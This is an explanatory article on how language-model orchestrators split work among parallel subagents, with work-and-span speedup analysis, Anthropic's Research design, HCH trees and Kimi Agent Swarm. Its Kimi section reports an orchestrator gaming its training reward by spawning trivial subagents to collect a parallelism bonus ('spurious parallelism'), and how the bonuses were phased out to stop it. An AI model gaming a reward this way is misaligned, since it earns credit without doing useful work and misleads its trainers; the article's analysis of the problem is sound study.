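# Parallel subagents in deployed language-model systems: which tasks split well and how the designs compare with HCH trees

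## Subagents, task trees and the limits of parallel work

In some AI products, one language model now divides a task, other models do the pieces, often at the same time, and the first model combines the results. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, works this way when the task calls for it, and so does OpenAI's Codex, where the feature left preview in March 2026. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, found the two designs very similar.

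Twenty models can read twenty documents in roughly the time one model needs to read one. But plenty of work can't be split this way. A programmer has to find a bug before fixing it, and a researcher has to know which company made a product before looking up that company's directors. Designers of these systems therefore have to work out which subtasks can run at the same time and which must wait for an earlier result. Computer scientists solved much of this problem decades ago for ordinary processors, and most of what they learned also applies to subagents.

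### One request from question to answer

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the Research feature in its Claude assistant. One example is a request for the names of all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500.

A plain chatbot would answer from memory and get many names wrong. An agent can do better because it has tools, such as a search engine and a program that opens web pages. It calls a tool, reads the result, uses it to choose the next step, and repeats this until it judges the task done. People have used the word "agent" for many things, and Willison welcomed Anthropic's decision to define it as a model that uses tools in a loop.

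A single agent would work through the companies one after another. Everything it reads goes into its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. This text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge for their models by the token. After thirty companies, the window holds a few hundred names scattered among many web pages. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page of the Codex documentation, calls it "context pollution" when noisy intermediate output buries the useful information, and "context rot" when the model performs worse as less relevant detail fills the conversation.

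With subagents, the agent that receives the same request acts as the orchestrator. It plans the work, divides the companies into batches, and starts a subagent with written instructions for each batch. A subagent is an ordinary agent that an orchestrator starts to do one piece of a task in a separate context window. It searches, reads, runs into dead ends, and returns a short written report, called the handoff, that leaves out the web pages it read. The orchestrator reads the handoffs, starts more subagents if a company is missing, and writes the answer. In Anthropic's system, a further step adds the citations.

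A subagent can greatly reduce the amount of text in the main agent's context. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The order history runs to more than 2,000 tokens, but the agent needs only 50 to 100 of them. A subagent can read the whole history and pass on just that part.

The orchestrator never receives what a subagent leaves out of its report, though. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a code review in which one subagent checks security and another checks the architecture. If the security subagent finds a login flaw that affects the architecture, it has to report the flaw to the orchestrator, which then has to identify it as relevant and pass it to the architecture subagent. Critical details often get lost after several such handoffs.

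A task tree shows who delegated what to whom, with the orchestrator at the top and its subagents below. Subagents could divide their pieces again, to any depth, but in practice the tree is usually shallow. By default, Codex lets an orchestrator start subagents but does not let those subagents start their own. OpenAI advises keeping this default because deeper delegation can multiply agents and increase token use and delays.

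Subagents do not necessarily work at the same time. Anthropic warns that unless a developer explicitly makes them parallel, they run one after another, and the user pays for many agents without gaining any speed. Sequential subagents may still be useful for keeping a noisy side task out of the main conversation, a benefit that is independent of speed.

### Splitting, repeating and discussing

People use "multi-agent" loosely, for systems that split a task as just described, systems in which several agents attempt the same task, and systems in which agents argue with one another.

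Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "sectioning" for breaking a task into independent subtasks and "voting" for running the same task several times to get several outputs. For example, a program can have a model review one piece of code for security holes under several different prompts, and flag the code if any review finds a problem. Voting improves reliability but does not make the task shorter. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that accuracy on early benchmarks often rose with the number of agents that answered a question and voted. However, five attempts cost about five times as much as one, and a system that waits for all the votes finishes only when the slowest attempt does.

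Discussion is also meant to improve accuracy. Agents read and criticise one another's answers, then revise their own. Some controlled studies found that this helped, but Mieczkowski and colleagues also cite evidence that language models tend to be agreeable, which can suppress the disagreement that debate depends on. Discussion also makes the job take longer, because each round has to wait for the one before it.

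Parallel subagents, as the term is used here, work on different pieces of one task, though the pieces may share material. An example prompt in the Codex documentation starts one subagent to look for security risks in a set of code changes, a second for gaps in the tests and a third for code that will be hard to maintain. This counts as splitting the task, even though all three read the same code, because each answers a different question and the orchestrator needs all the answers.

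### Two designs from 2024

Microsoft's Magentic-One, from November 2024, had an orchestrator that delegated to specialist agents, but it ran them one at a time. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes four specialists: one operated a web browser, one read files, one wrote code and one ran it. The orchestrator wrote the known facts, some educated guesses and a plan in a "task ledger". At each turn, it checked whether the task was complete, whether the team was repeating itself and whether it was making progress, then chose the next agent and its instructions. It always chose a single agent, and *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, a 2025 paper that builds on the system, describes it as calling its specialists "in turn". Asked to survey the past month's papers on AI safety, Magentic-One would send the browser agent to find and download them,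 the file agent to read them and the coding agent to make slides. Ten agents could have read ten papers at the same time, but Magentic-One had only one file agent. Dividing the work by tool did make it easy to add or remove a specialist. The system did well for its time, completing 38% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants on which people scored 92%. Most problems needed dozens of model calls, which perhaps cost several dollars and took tens of minutes per task. When the researchers replaced the orchestrator with a simple one that only picked the next speaker, performance fell by 31%, so the planning helped even though the agents did not work in parallel.

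A month later Anthropic published *Building effective agents*, which distinguished workflows, in which a programmer sets the path in code, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Sectioning was classed as a workflow because the programmer decides beforehand how to divide the task. For example, one model might answer the user while another screens the message for inappropriate content. For tasks that nobody can divide beforehand, such as a change to a program that may affect two files or forty, Anthropic described a pattern it called "orchestrator-workers". A central model reads the request, chooses the subtasks, hands them out and combines the results. Sample code published with the post, *Orchestrator workers* (2024), contrasted this with hardcoded parallel steps that produce the same variations whatever the context. Anthropic advised developers to start with the simplest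 thing that might work, which for many applications was a single well-made model call, and to add complexity only where it demonstrably improved the outcome. The systems of the following two years combined sectioning with orchestrator-workers, so that a model chose the subtasks during the task and they then ran in parallel.

### Total work and serial depth

To estimate how much time parallel subagents can save, we can describe a task with two numbers, both counted in steps. A step is one turn of an agent's loop, in which the model reads, calls a tool and gets the result.

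The total work, *W*, is the number of steps taken by all the agents together. The serial depth, *D*, is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step needs the one before. The computer scientist Julian Shun (2018), in *Races and Parallelism*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls them "work" and "span" and derives two limits on the running time *T* with *P* workers:

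- *T* ≥ *W* / *P*, because *P* workers can take at most *P* steps at once.
- *T* ≥ *D*, because extra workers cannot shorten a chain in which every step waits for the last.

The speedup is the time one worker would take divided by the time the team takes, or *W* / *T*. Since *T* cannot fall below *D*, the speedup cannot exceed *W* / *D*, however many workers there are.

When one piece of work follows another, their total work and serial depth both add up. When two pieces run side by side, their total work still adds up, but the combined depth is that of the deeper piece.

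Suppose an orchestrator spends 5 steps planning a research task, 20 independent look-ups take 10 steps each, and the orchestrator spends 5 more steps on the synthesis. The total work is 5 + 200 + 5 = 210 steps. The longest chain consists of the planning, one look-up and the synthesis, so the serial depth is 5 + 10 + 5 = 20 steps. The speedup is at most 210 / 20 = 10.5.

With fewer subagents than look-ups it is smaller. If each look-up stays with one subagent, the times come out like this:

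| Subagents working at once | Running time (steps) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 7 |
| 19 | 30 | 7 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 10.5 |

Nineteen subagents are no faster than ten at a task made up of twenty equally long look-ups, because one look-up is left over after the first round and the task isn't finished until a second round completes it. With a hundred subagents, eighty have nothing to do.

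If each look-up instead needs the answer to the previous one, the total work is still 210, but the longest chain includes all of it, so the serial depth is also 210 and there is no speedup. If the orchestrator starts twenty subagents, at any moment nineteen of them will be waiting for an earlier answer or guessing it.

Most real tasks lie somewhere in between. Suppose that ten look-ups come first, the orchestrator spends 5 steps revising its plan, and the other ten look-ups depend on the revision. The total work is then 215 steps with a depth of 35, so the speedup is at most 6.1. Or suppose that all twenty look-ups are independent but one is hard and takes 40 steps. The total work rises to 240 steps and the depth to 50, which reduces the maximum speedup to 4.8, less than half of what it would be without the slow look-up.

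It is hard to tell from the wording of a request whether its steps can run in parallel. Fourney and colleagues quote two one-sentence benchmark questions that illustrate this. One asks which two of the cities where American presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. A subagent for each step would help here, because once an agent has the list of cities, it can look up their coordinates in any order or all at once. The other asks how many comments with more downvotes than upvotes belong to the user who made the latest post on a certain forum. A subagent for each step would be nearly useless for this question, because the agent must find the post to identify the user, and identify the user to find the comments.

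Amdahl's law gives a looser limit: if a fraction *f* of the work must run serially, the speedup is at most 1 / *f*. In the worked example, only the planning and the synthesis, 10 steps of 210, are serial in that sense, so the law would allow a speedup of 21. The actual limit is half that, because each look-up is itself a chain of ten steps, while the law treats the look-ups as if they could be divided without limit. Shun makes the same point with a graph of 18 steps, of which 3 are strictly serial. Amdahl's law permits a speedup of 6, but the longest chain has 9 steps, so the speedup is at most 2.

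The same limits broadly apply to language models, although models are much less predictable than processors. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty programming subtasks, assigned in advance so that the agents had little to negotiate. In one version eighteen of the subtasks were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in a third sixteen depended on one another. The speedups followed the order that Amdahl's law predicts, and extra agents gave practically no speedup in the most serial version. Even in the most parallel version, the teams' speedup of about 2.2 was significantly below the bound of about 3.6 for five agents and work that is 90% parallel. The shortfall came mainly from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below the bound.

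### What the formula leaves out

The bound assumes that dividing the work does not add to it. With agents it nearly always does. *SquidAgent*, a paper from October 2026 on when to run agents in parallel, separates two extra costs. A single agent explores a task once and then reuses what it has learned, while parallel workers each have to discover the same conventions and assumptions again. The paper calls this the re-exploration cost. Then somebody has to repair the places where the separate outputs do not fit together, which is the alignment cost. (The word has nothing to do here with the alignment of AI with human aims.)

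Repeated setup mainly increases total work, while coordination increases running time. Some invented numbers for the worked example illustrate the difference. Suppose an agent needs 6 steps to get its bearings before the first look-up. A single agent does this once and finishes in 216 steps. Twenty subagents each do it, but at the same time, so the team finishes in 26 steps, more than eight times as fast. Total work rises by half, to 330 steps, and the bill rises by roughly the same proportion. Now suppose the orchestrator also spends 4 steps reconciling each handoff with the others. This adds 80 steps, which run in series because the orchestrator does them all. The running time rises to 106 steps, and the speedup falls to about 2. At 10 steps per handoff, the team needs 226 steps and is slower than the single agent.

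Duplicated exploration mostly costs money, and reconciliation takes time. *SquidAgent* proposes that the orchestrator estimate the cost of a group of subtasks with and without parallelism, and run them in parallel only if the parallel estimate is strictly lower. The rule is reasonable, but it depends on the accuracy of estimates that the orchestrator has to make before the work is done.

The overhead appears to be large in practice. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and the company says they often take longer overall. It recommends parallel agents more for thoroughness than for speed. *W* / *D* is therefore best read as an upper limit, and a real system may fall far short of it.

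UT Austin's lecture slides *Parallel subagents* borrow a test from parallel programming to tell which subtasks are independent. The test lists what each subtask reads and writes, and two subtasks conflict if either one writes something that the other reads or writes. Agents that only read therefore never conflict, which is one reason research splits more easily than coding. When two agents independently change the same part of a codebase, they produce a merge conflict, and someone has to decide which version to keep.

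The same test yields a schedule. In the slides' example, a programmer must first settle an interface, the agreed way in which parts of a program call one another. The parser, the documentation and the speed tests can then be done in parallel. The integration tests can start only when all three are finished, and the release must come after the integration tests. The orchestrator should start a subtask whose requirements are complete whenever a worker is free. Shun shows that the running time is then at most *W* / *P* + *D*, which is never more than twice the optimum.

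According to the slides, the test can miss some dependencies. Two agents may work in different files and still depend on a shared assumption that changes while they work, such as what a customer record contains. A list of files won't show this dependency, and neither will a task tree, which records who delegated to whom but not which sibling needs another's result.

### HCH

The theoretical relative of these systems is older than all of them. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), defined it in January 2016 in a post called *Humans Consulting HCH*. Imagine a person, Hugh, who has a machine that answers questions. The machine answers by imitating perfectly what Hugh himself would say if he were asked the question and had the same machine to consult. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on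 without end. The name is an acronym that contains itself: HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano put it forward as the best precise model he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude with far more help in thinking than anyone really has, and in the same breath called it a "pretty problematic model", a verdict for which critics have since supplied further grounds. Nobody can build a perfect imitator, so he also defined a version that uses a real prediction algorithm, whose output is the algorithm's prediction of what the human would say after consulting that same version. A small tree might look like this, with a copy of Hugh at every line:

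```
Should the town build a bridge?
├── How many people would use it?
├── What would it cost?
│   ├── What did similar bridges cost?
│   └── How far have building prices risen since?
└── Who would be worse off?
```

Six copies of Hugh answer six questions, and each sees only his own question and the answers to any sub-questions he asks. Under the definition, Hugh may ask his three sub-questions all at once, or he may wait to learn the cost before asking who would be worse off. The serial depth of the tree depends on which he does.

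## Anthropic's Research feature and web research by subagents

The language model in Anthropic's Research feature can send out all its sub-questions at once or wait for one answer before asking the next, the same choice Hugh has in the bridge example. Anthropic released the feature in April 2025 and two months later described how it works, what it gained and the problems it ran into. Nearly all the numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and some are weaker evidence than they seem.

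### From question to cited report

The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, starts by analyzing the question and writing a plan. It saves the plan to a memory outside its context window because the system cuts text from the context once it exceeds 200,000 tokens. Without the plan, the orchestrator might have no record of which parts of the question it had already assigned to subagents.

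Next it starts its subagents, each with a separate research task. Anthropic's example is a question about the companies building AI agents in 2025. Each subagent searches the web, judges the results, and uses that judgement to write its next search. It then returns a list of companies.

The orchestrator reads the lists and decides whether they contain enough information. If they don't, it can start more subagents or change its strategy, so a second round can search for things that only the first round showed were relevant. Retrieval-augmented generation, an older method, fetches the passages most similar to the question only once and answers from those.

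When the orchestrator decides the research is sufficient, the system passes the findings to a citation agent, which searches the documents for the passages that support each claim in the report. This agent needs the finished report, so it can't start earlier. A run therefore alternates between stages in which one agent plans, combines findings or adds citations, and stages in which several agents search at once.

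Results lose detail when one agent passes them to another. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting a subagent save a long result, such as a table or a piece of code, to a file and give the orchestrator only a reference to it. The result then reaches the final answer without another model rewriting it.

### What goes into an assignment

A subagent starts with an empty context window, so its only information about the task is what the orchestrator writes for it. Anthropic says each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

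Anthropic learned that subagents need detailed assignments from an early version in which the orchestrator could write instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. A better assignment might ask for the carmakers that stopped production in 2021 for lack of chips, with dates and sources, and state that another subagent is covering the present day. Stating who covers what matters more in parallel work than in sequential work. A single agent can see the results of its earlier searches in its context window, but two subagents running the same search at the same time have no way of noticing the duplication.

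Failures also led to the guidance on tools and sources. An agent can't succeed if it searches the web for something that exists only in a company's internal messages. Early agents also tended to choose content farms (sites written to rank high in search engines) over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs, a pattern that human testers noticed but the automated tests missed.

Some early versions of Research started 50 subagents for a simple query. In others, agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist or distracted one another with constant updates. Models were bad at estimating how much effort a question needed, so Anthropic wrote rules into the orchestrator's instructions. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison gets 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each. Complex research may get more than ten subagents, with clearly divided responsibilities.

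These rules are based on a question's complexity, which is only loosely related to whether its parts are independent. Finding the author of a forum's latest post and then counting that person's unpopular comments could become quite complex if the forum were badly organised, but ten subagents still wouldn't help because the second step depends on the first. The orchestrator has to identify such dependencies itself when it makes the plan.

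### The 90.2% result

On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Stronger models do not explain the improvement, because Sonnet 4 was the smaller and cheaper of the two.

Anthropic illustrates the difference with a search for the board members of S&P 500 companies. The team found the correct answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed. In *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, the newsletter writer theaiengineer counts 65 companies on the list and estimates that a single agent would need at least 65 sequential searches, plus a few hundred more to resolve ambiguous names. The task suits subagents very well because each company's board can be looked up independently, each look-up is short, and the orchestrator only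 has to join the resulting lists.

Anthropic did not publish the scores behind the 90.2% figure. If it is a relative gain and scores run from 0 to 100%, the single agent cannot have scored above 52.6%, because a 90.2% gain would then take the score past 100%. A rise from 10% to 19% would fit the figure, and so would a rise from 50% to 95%, though the resulting systems would differ greatly in how useful they are to a customer.

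The company also did not publish the questions, their number, how often it ran each one, the margin of error, or how many tokens each side used. It did describe how it tests research agents in general. Developers began with about twenty queries, and a language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 on criteria such as factual accuracy, completeness and source quality. It is unclear whether the 90.2% came from that procedure. If it did, and the set was still that small, each question would have counted for about 5% of the total score.

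Anthropic says that its system excels at "breadth-first" queries, which pursue several independent directions at once. An evaluation made up mostly of such queries would show that subagents help with them, but would provide little evidence about whether subagents help with questions that go deep in one direction.

### More tokens or a better division of labour

In Anthropic's data, an agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. At the same price per token, a multi-agent run that replaces a two-cent chat would cost around thirty cents. A lawyer doing research could easily afford that, but a free service that answers millions of questions could not. Anthropic concluded that the task has to be valuable enough to justify the cost of the extra performance.

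By these two figures, a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (15 / 4 = 3.75). If the same was true in the internal evaluation, the team may have outperformed the single agent because it divided the work well, or because almost any way of using that many more tokens would have helped.

Anthropic also analyzed performance on a different test, BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark that asks browsing agents for facts that are hard to find on the web. The number of tokens used, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together accounted for 95% of the variance in performance. The number of tokens alone accounted for 80%.

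That share has an exact meaning in the usual sort of analysis, where a statistician fits a line that predicts each run's score *s* from the tokens it used. Write *ŝ* for the predicted score and *s̄* for the average score of all runs. The share of variance explained is then

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*s* − *ŝ*)² / Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²

With *R*² at 0.8, the squared errors of the prediction add up to a fifth of what they would be if one simply guessed the average every time. So anyone who knew how many tokens a run had used could predict its score rather well. But the formula contains nothing about who used the tokens, and this is why the finding can't settle the question. Some invented scores show the problem:

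| Tokens (relative) | Who did the work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent | 20 |
| 2 | One agent | 30 |
| 4 | One agent | 40 |
| 8 | A team | 50 |
| 16 | A team | 60 |

Each doubling adds ten points, so the number of doublings explains all of the variance. This doesn't show whether the team's structure helped, because nobody here has run a single agent on 8 or 16 units. A single agent might have gone on to score 50 and 60, in which case the team was only a way to use more tokens. Or it might have stayed at 40 because its context window was full, in which case the later doublings were useful only because the agents divided the work. *R*² would be the same in either case. Anthropic did not publish the individual runs, so outsiders cannot check whether its data also lack single-agent runs at high token counts.

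Anthropic combines the two explanations. It says that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem", and that separate context windows let them use tokens on tasks too large for one agent. This is plausible for the search for board members, whose names are scattered across hundreds of pages. It is less obvious for tasks that fit in one window, and even on large tasks a single agent can use more tokens by summarising its notes, clearing its window and continuing. Only a test that gives the single agent and the multi-agent system the same amount of computation can separate the explanations, and other researchers have since run several.

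In the same analysis, upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. The case for teams may therefore weaken over time, since a developer with a hard task could wait a few months for a better model instead of adding subagents.

### What parallel search did to the running time

Anthropic reports that working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, compared with its early agents, which searched one step at a time. The orchestrator now starts 3 to 5 subagents together, and each subagent calls three or more tools at once.

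A 90% cut in time is a tenfold speedup, but by the first of Shun's limits, five subagents alone can be at most five times as fast as one, a cut of 80%. If each subagent also runs three searches at a time, the limit rises to fifteen times as fast, a cut of 93%. The reported figure is close to that limit, and "up to" presumably means it describes the best queries. The figure is consistent with Anthropic's later warning that teams often take longer than a single agent, because it compares a parallel system with a sequential version of itself, and a single agent may do far less work.

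Anthropic also saved a lot of time without parallelism. It had an agent try out a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrite the tool's description so that other agents would avoid the mistakes it had made. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

As of June 2025 the orchestrator waited for every subagent in a batch to finish before it did anything else, so each round lasted as long as its slowest member. If subagent *i* takes time *s*(*r*, *i*) in round *r*, and the orchestrator then needs time *m*(*r*) to read the handoffs and decide what to do, the whole run takes

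*T* = planning + Σ over rounds [ max over *i* of *s*(*r*, *i*) + *m*(*r*) ] + citations

Suppose that five subagents take 2, 3, 3, 4 and 12 minutes, and that each of the first four reports needs a 5-minute follow-up. An orchestrator that waits for the whole batch starts the follow-ups at minute 12 and finishes at minute 17. One that acted on each report as it arrived would have all four follow-ups by minute 9 and finish at minute 12, when the slowest subagent returned. (Both figures leave out the orchestrator's reading time.) The batch design therefore adds five minutes that the question doesn't require.

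While it waits, the orchestrator also can't steer subagents that are already running, and the subagents can't coordinate with each other. If one discovers early on that two companies on the list have merged, the subagent assigned to the other company carries on as before. Anthropic kept the batches because they make coordination simpler. Letting subagents report at any time would make it harder to combine results, keep every agent's picture of the task consistent and stop one agent's error from spreading. Anthropic expected the gains from dropping batches to justify the added complexity as models became able to handle longer tasks.

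### Coding, and the advice of 2026

In 2025, Anthropic thought its design suited most coding tasks less well than research, because coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel and agents were not yet good at delegating to one another and coordinating in real time. More generally, it advised against using multiple agents when they all need the same context or when their work depends heavily on each other's. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, went further in the same month and argued against building multi-agent systems at all.

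Some parts of a coding job do look like research, though. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a programmer adding a feature to a large codebase. This involves side tasks such as tracing how an existing service handles logins, finding the shared function that formats dates, and checking whether a suitable button or menu already exists. None of these tasks needs the full context of the project, and they can't cause merge conflicts because they only read code. A subagent can therefore do each of them while the main agent writes all the code.

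In January 2026 Cara Phillips and four colleagues at Anthropic turned such observations into general guidance, *Building multi-agent systems*. The technology blog gu-log (2026) summed up its argument as "most people don't need multi-agent at all". Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, likewise reports a warning that most teams don't need multiple agents, and three situations in which several agents are worth the overhead: when a side task would fill the main agent's context window with irrelevant text, when the work splits into independent parts, and when agents need to specialise, for instance because one agent has so many tools that it often picks the wrong one.

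The guidance also recommends dividing work by the context it needs, rather than by type of work, as software teams often do when one person writes a feature and another tests it. Anthropic would give the feature and its tests to the same agent, because the agent that wrote the feature already knows what the tests need to cover, while a separate tester would have to learn it from a handoff. It makes an exception for checks that need hardly any background, such as whether a finished program does what the customer asked for.

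In April 2026, Anthropic followed this with five patterns for coordinating agents and repeated its 2024 advice to start with the simplest. On October 22, 2026, it published advice on removing subagents from existing systems. Many developers had built subagents to avoid cluttering the main agent with instructions and tools. A single agent can now start with a short overview and load details only when it needs them, which the company says can improve quality and reduce cost and delay.

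Less than three weeks later, the same company reported that a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning a proof that a computer can check line by line. The agents worked with general tools and a shared database. This result is consistent with the earlier report. One reason for using subagents was to protect a small and easily confused context window, and this reason has weakened as models and their tools improved. Another reason, which still holds, is that subagents can work in parallel. Even a very good agent takes one step at a time, and a very large proof contains many statements that different agents can work on separately.

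### Searching DNA databases with 950 agents

Anthropic has used almost as many agents, about 950, for a project in biology. On September 23, 2026, it announced that these Claude agents, working over 21 hours, had found an unusual arrangement of genes in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents this as an early result from a new laboratory, where agents look for interesting proteins in databases and human scientists run the experiments.

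*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, gives the technical account. Biologists usually search sequence databases with a program that collects relatives of a known gene and sorts them by features chosen beforehand, so it misses any oddity those features don't cover. An expert who looks at the sequences can notice such oddities, but nobody can look at billions of sequences. The researchers wanted to know whether language models could do the expert's part at scale.

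They chose reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, as their test case, and used copies of Claude Code to survey the stretches of DNA around the genes that encode them. This work splits by data, because an agent can examine one stretch without knowing what the other agents have found. The survey drew on 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins, or two million for each agent. To cover them all in 21 hours, each agent would have had to examine 26 clusters a second, so ordinary software must have filtered out most of the clusters and left the agents far fewer to examine closely. If all 950 agents ran the whole time, they worked nearly 20,000 hours in total, which would take a single agent more than two years.

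One agent noticed a long series of repeats, each about 200 letters of DNA, next to a reverse transcriptase gene and a partner gene. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, says the agent spotted the repeats "by eye". Yoon and colleagues write that the session transcripts show the model reading the DNA directly and recognising that the pattern was atypical. They also traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an odd series of repeats.

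The new system's function was still unknown when Anthropic announced it, and some biologists thought the company had celebrated too early. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, mentions a widely shared post by a biologist who said that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. On this view, the discovery lies in working out what the cluster does. The criticism fits the distinction between total work and serial depth fairly well. Searching the database takes an enormous amount of work but has little serial depth, so 950 agents can share it. Working out a function takes a chain of experiments in which each result determines the next experiment, so a thousand agents would spend most of that time waiting for laboratory results.

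Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by his team there. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the team had been studying these enzymes for four years. It had discussed the work with Claude, and Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that Claude's training had not included users' transcripts and that the company's biologists had no access to them.

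Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had written that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The transcripts are decent evidence that an agent noticed the repeats without help, but they don't show how much people had narrowed the search before it began. By the researchers' own account, people chose the enzyme family, which may have been the most valuable step in the plan because the search was so wide. Mestre also said that he would stop using Claude.

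## Kimi Agent Swarm and training an orchestrator to work in parallel

Anthropic stopped its orchestrator from starting 50 subagents for a simple query by adding rules to the orchestrator's instructions. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, trained its orchestrator instead. It released Agent Swarm with the Kimi K2.5 model on January 27, 2026, and published a technical report in February. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) explains how the orchestrator learned to divide tasks and how the team measured the length of a parallel run.

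The orchestrator can search the web, open pages and run code. It also has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and a written description of its role, and another that gives a subagent a task. It can assign many tasks at once, and each subagent returns a single message when it finishes. The subagents are all versions of Kimi K2.5, so a "Physics Researcher" and a "Fact Checker" differ mainly in what the orchestrator wrote for them.

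One example in Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* is a request for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. The orchestrator first researches and defines the niches, then starts 100 subagents to search them in parallel. The niches must be defined before their creators can be ranked, but after that no search depends on the results of another.

### Why only the orchestrator learns

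Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores. This is harder with a team, because a score for the final answer doesn't identify which agent was responsible for it. Suppose an orchestrator sends five subagents to find the founding dates of five companies, and one returns the wrong date. The final answer is then wrong, and a low score for everyone would discourage a sensible plan and four correct searches along with the mistake. Likewise, a subagent's error can go undetected if the final answer is still correct.

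Training all the agents together can also be unstable because the subagents change along with the orchestrator, so a plan that suits them now may not suit them later.

The Kimi Team avoided both problems by running the subagents on fixed copies of the model from earlier in its training. Only the orchestrator's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) changed. The orchestrator read and acted on a subagent's message much as it would a web page. The team started with small subagents to make training more efficient and switched to larger ones later.

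The disadvantage is that the subagents learn nothing from this training. If they tend to leave out something the orchestrator needs, training can only teach the orchestrator to ask for it.

### Two ways to delegate badly

The score for an attempt has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ · *r*(parallel) + λ₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(perf)

Here *r*(perf) measures how good the final result is, *r*(parallel) is a bonus for starting subagents, and *r*(finish) is a bonus that depends on the share of subtasks the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the bonuses.

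Moonshot added the bonus for starting subagents to prevent what it calls "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator has subagents available but does everything itself. In a made-up example, an orchestrator early in training might score 0.5 when it works alone and 0.4 when it delegates, because it still delegates badly. If only the result counted, it would learn to stop delegating before it got good at it. A bonus of 0.2 raises the score for delegating to 0.6, so the orchestrator keeps practising, and its delegated answers might eventually earn 0.7 without any bonus. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for a later version, describes serial collapse slightly differently, as handing the whole task to one subagent, which also leaves nothing running in parallel.

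An orchestrator can collect the bonus for starting subagents even if they do nothing useful. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism" and uses the bonus for finished subtasks to discourage it. Few subagents will finish if their jobs are vague or impossible. But the orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial jobs, because neither bonus depends on whether a subtask was needed.

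Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the result. In the invented example, the orchestrator would keep delegating where that earns 0.7. On a task that doesn't divide well, delegating might still earn only 0.4, and the orchestrator would do better to work alone.

The training is hard to reproduce because the full algorithm is not public, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, points out. The Kimi Team also gives no results for training without the bonuses, so it is unclear how much the bonuses helped.

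### Critical steps

The Kimi Team also limited the length of each orchestrator run, which it measured in "critical steps" rather than total steps. A limit on total steps would give the orchestrator no reason to work in parallel, since sharing the work doesn't reduce that total.

A run consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents and waits for them. The length of a stage is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, usually one, plus the number taken by the slowest subagent in the group. Adding up the stages gives

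critical steps = Σ over stages *t* [ *S*(main, *t*) + max over *i* of *S*(sub *i*, *t*) ]

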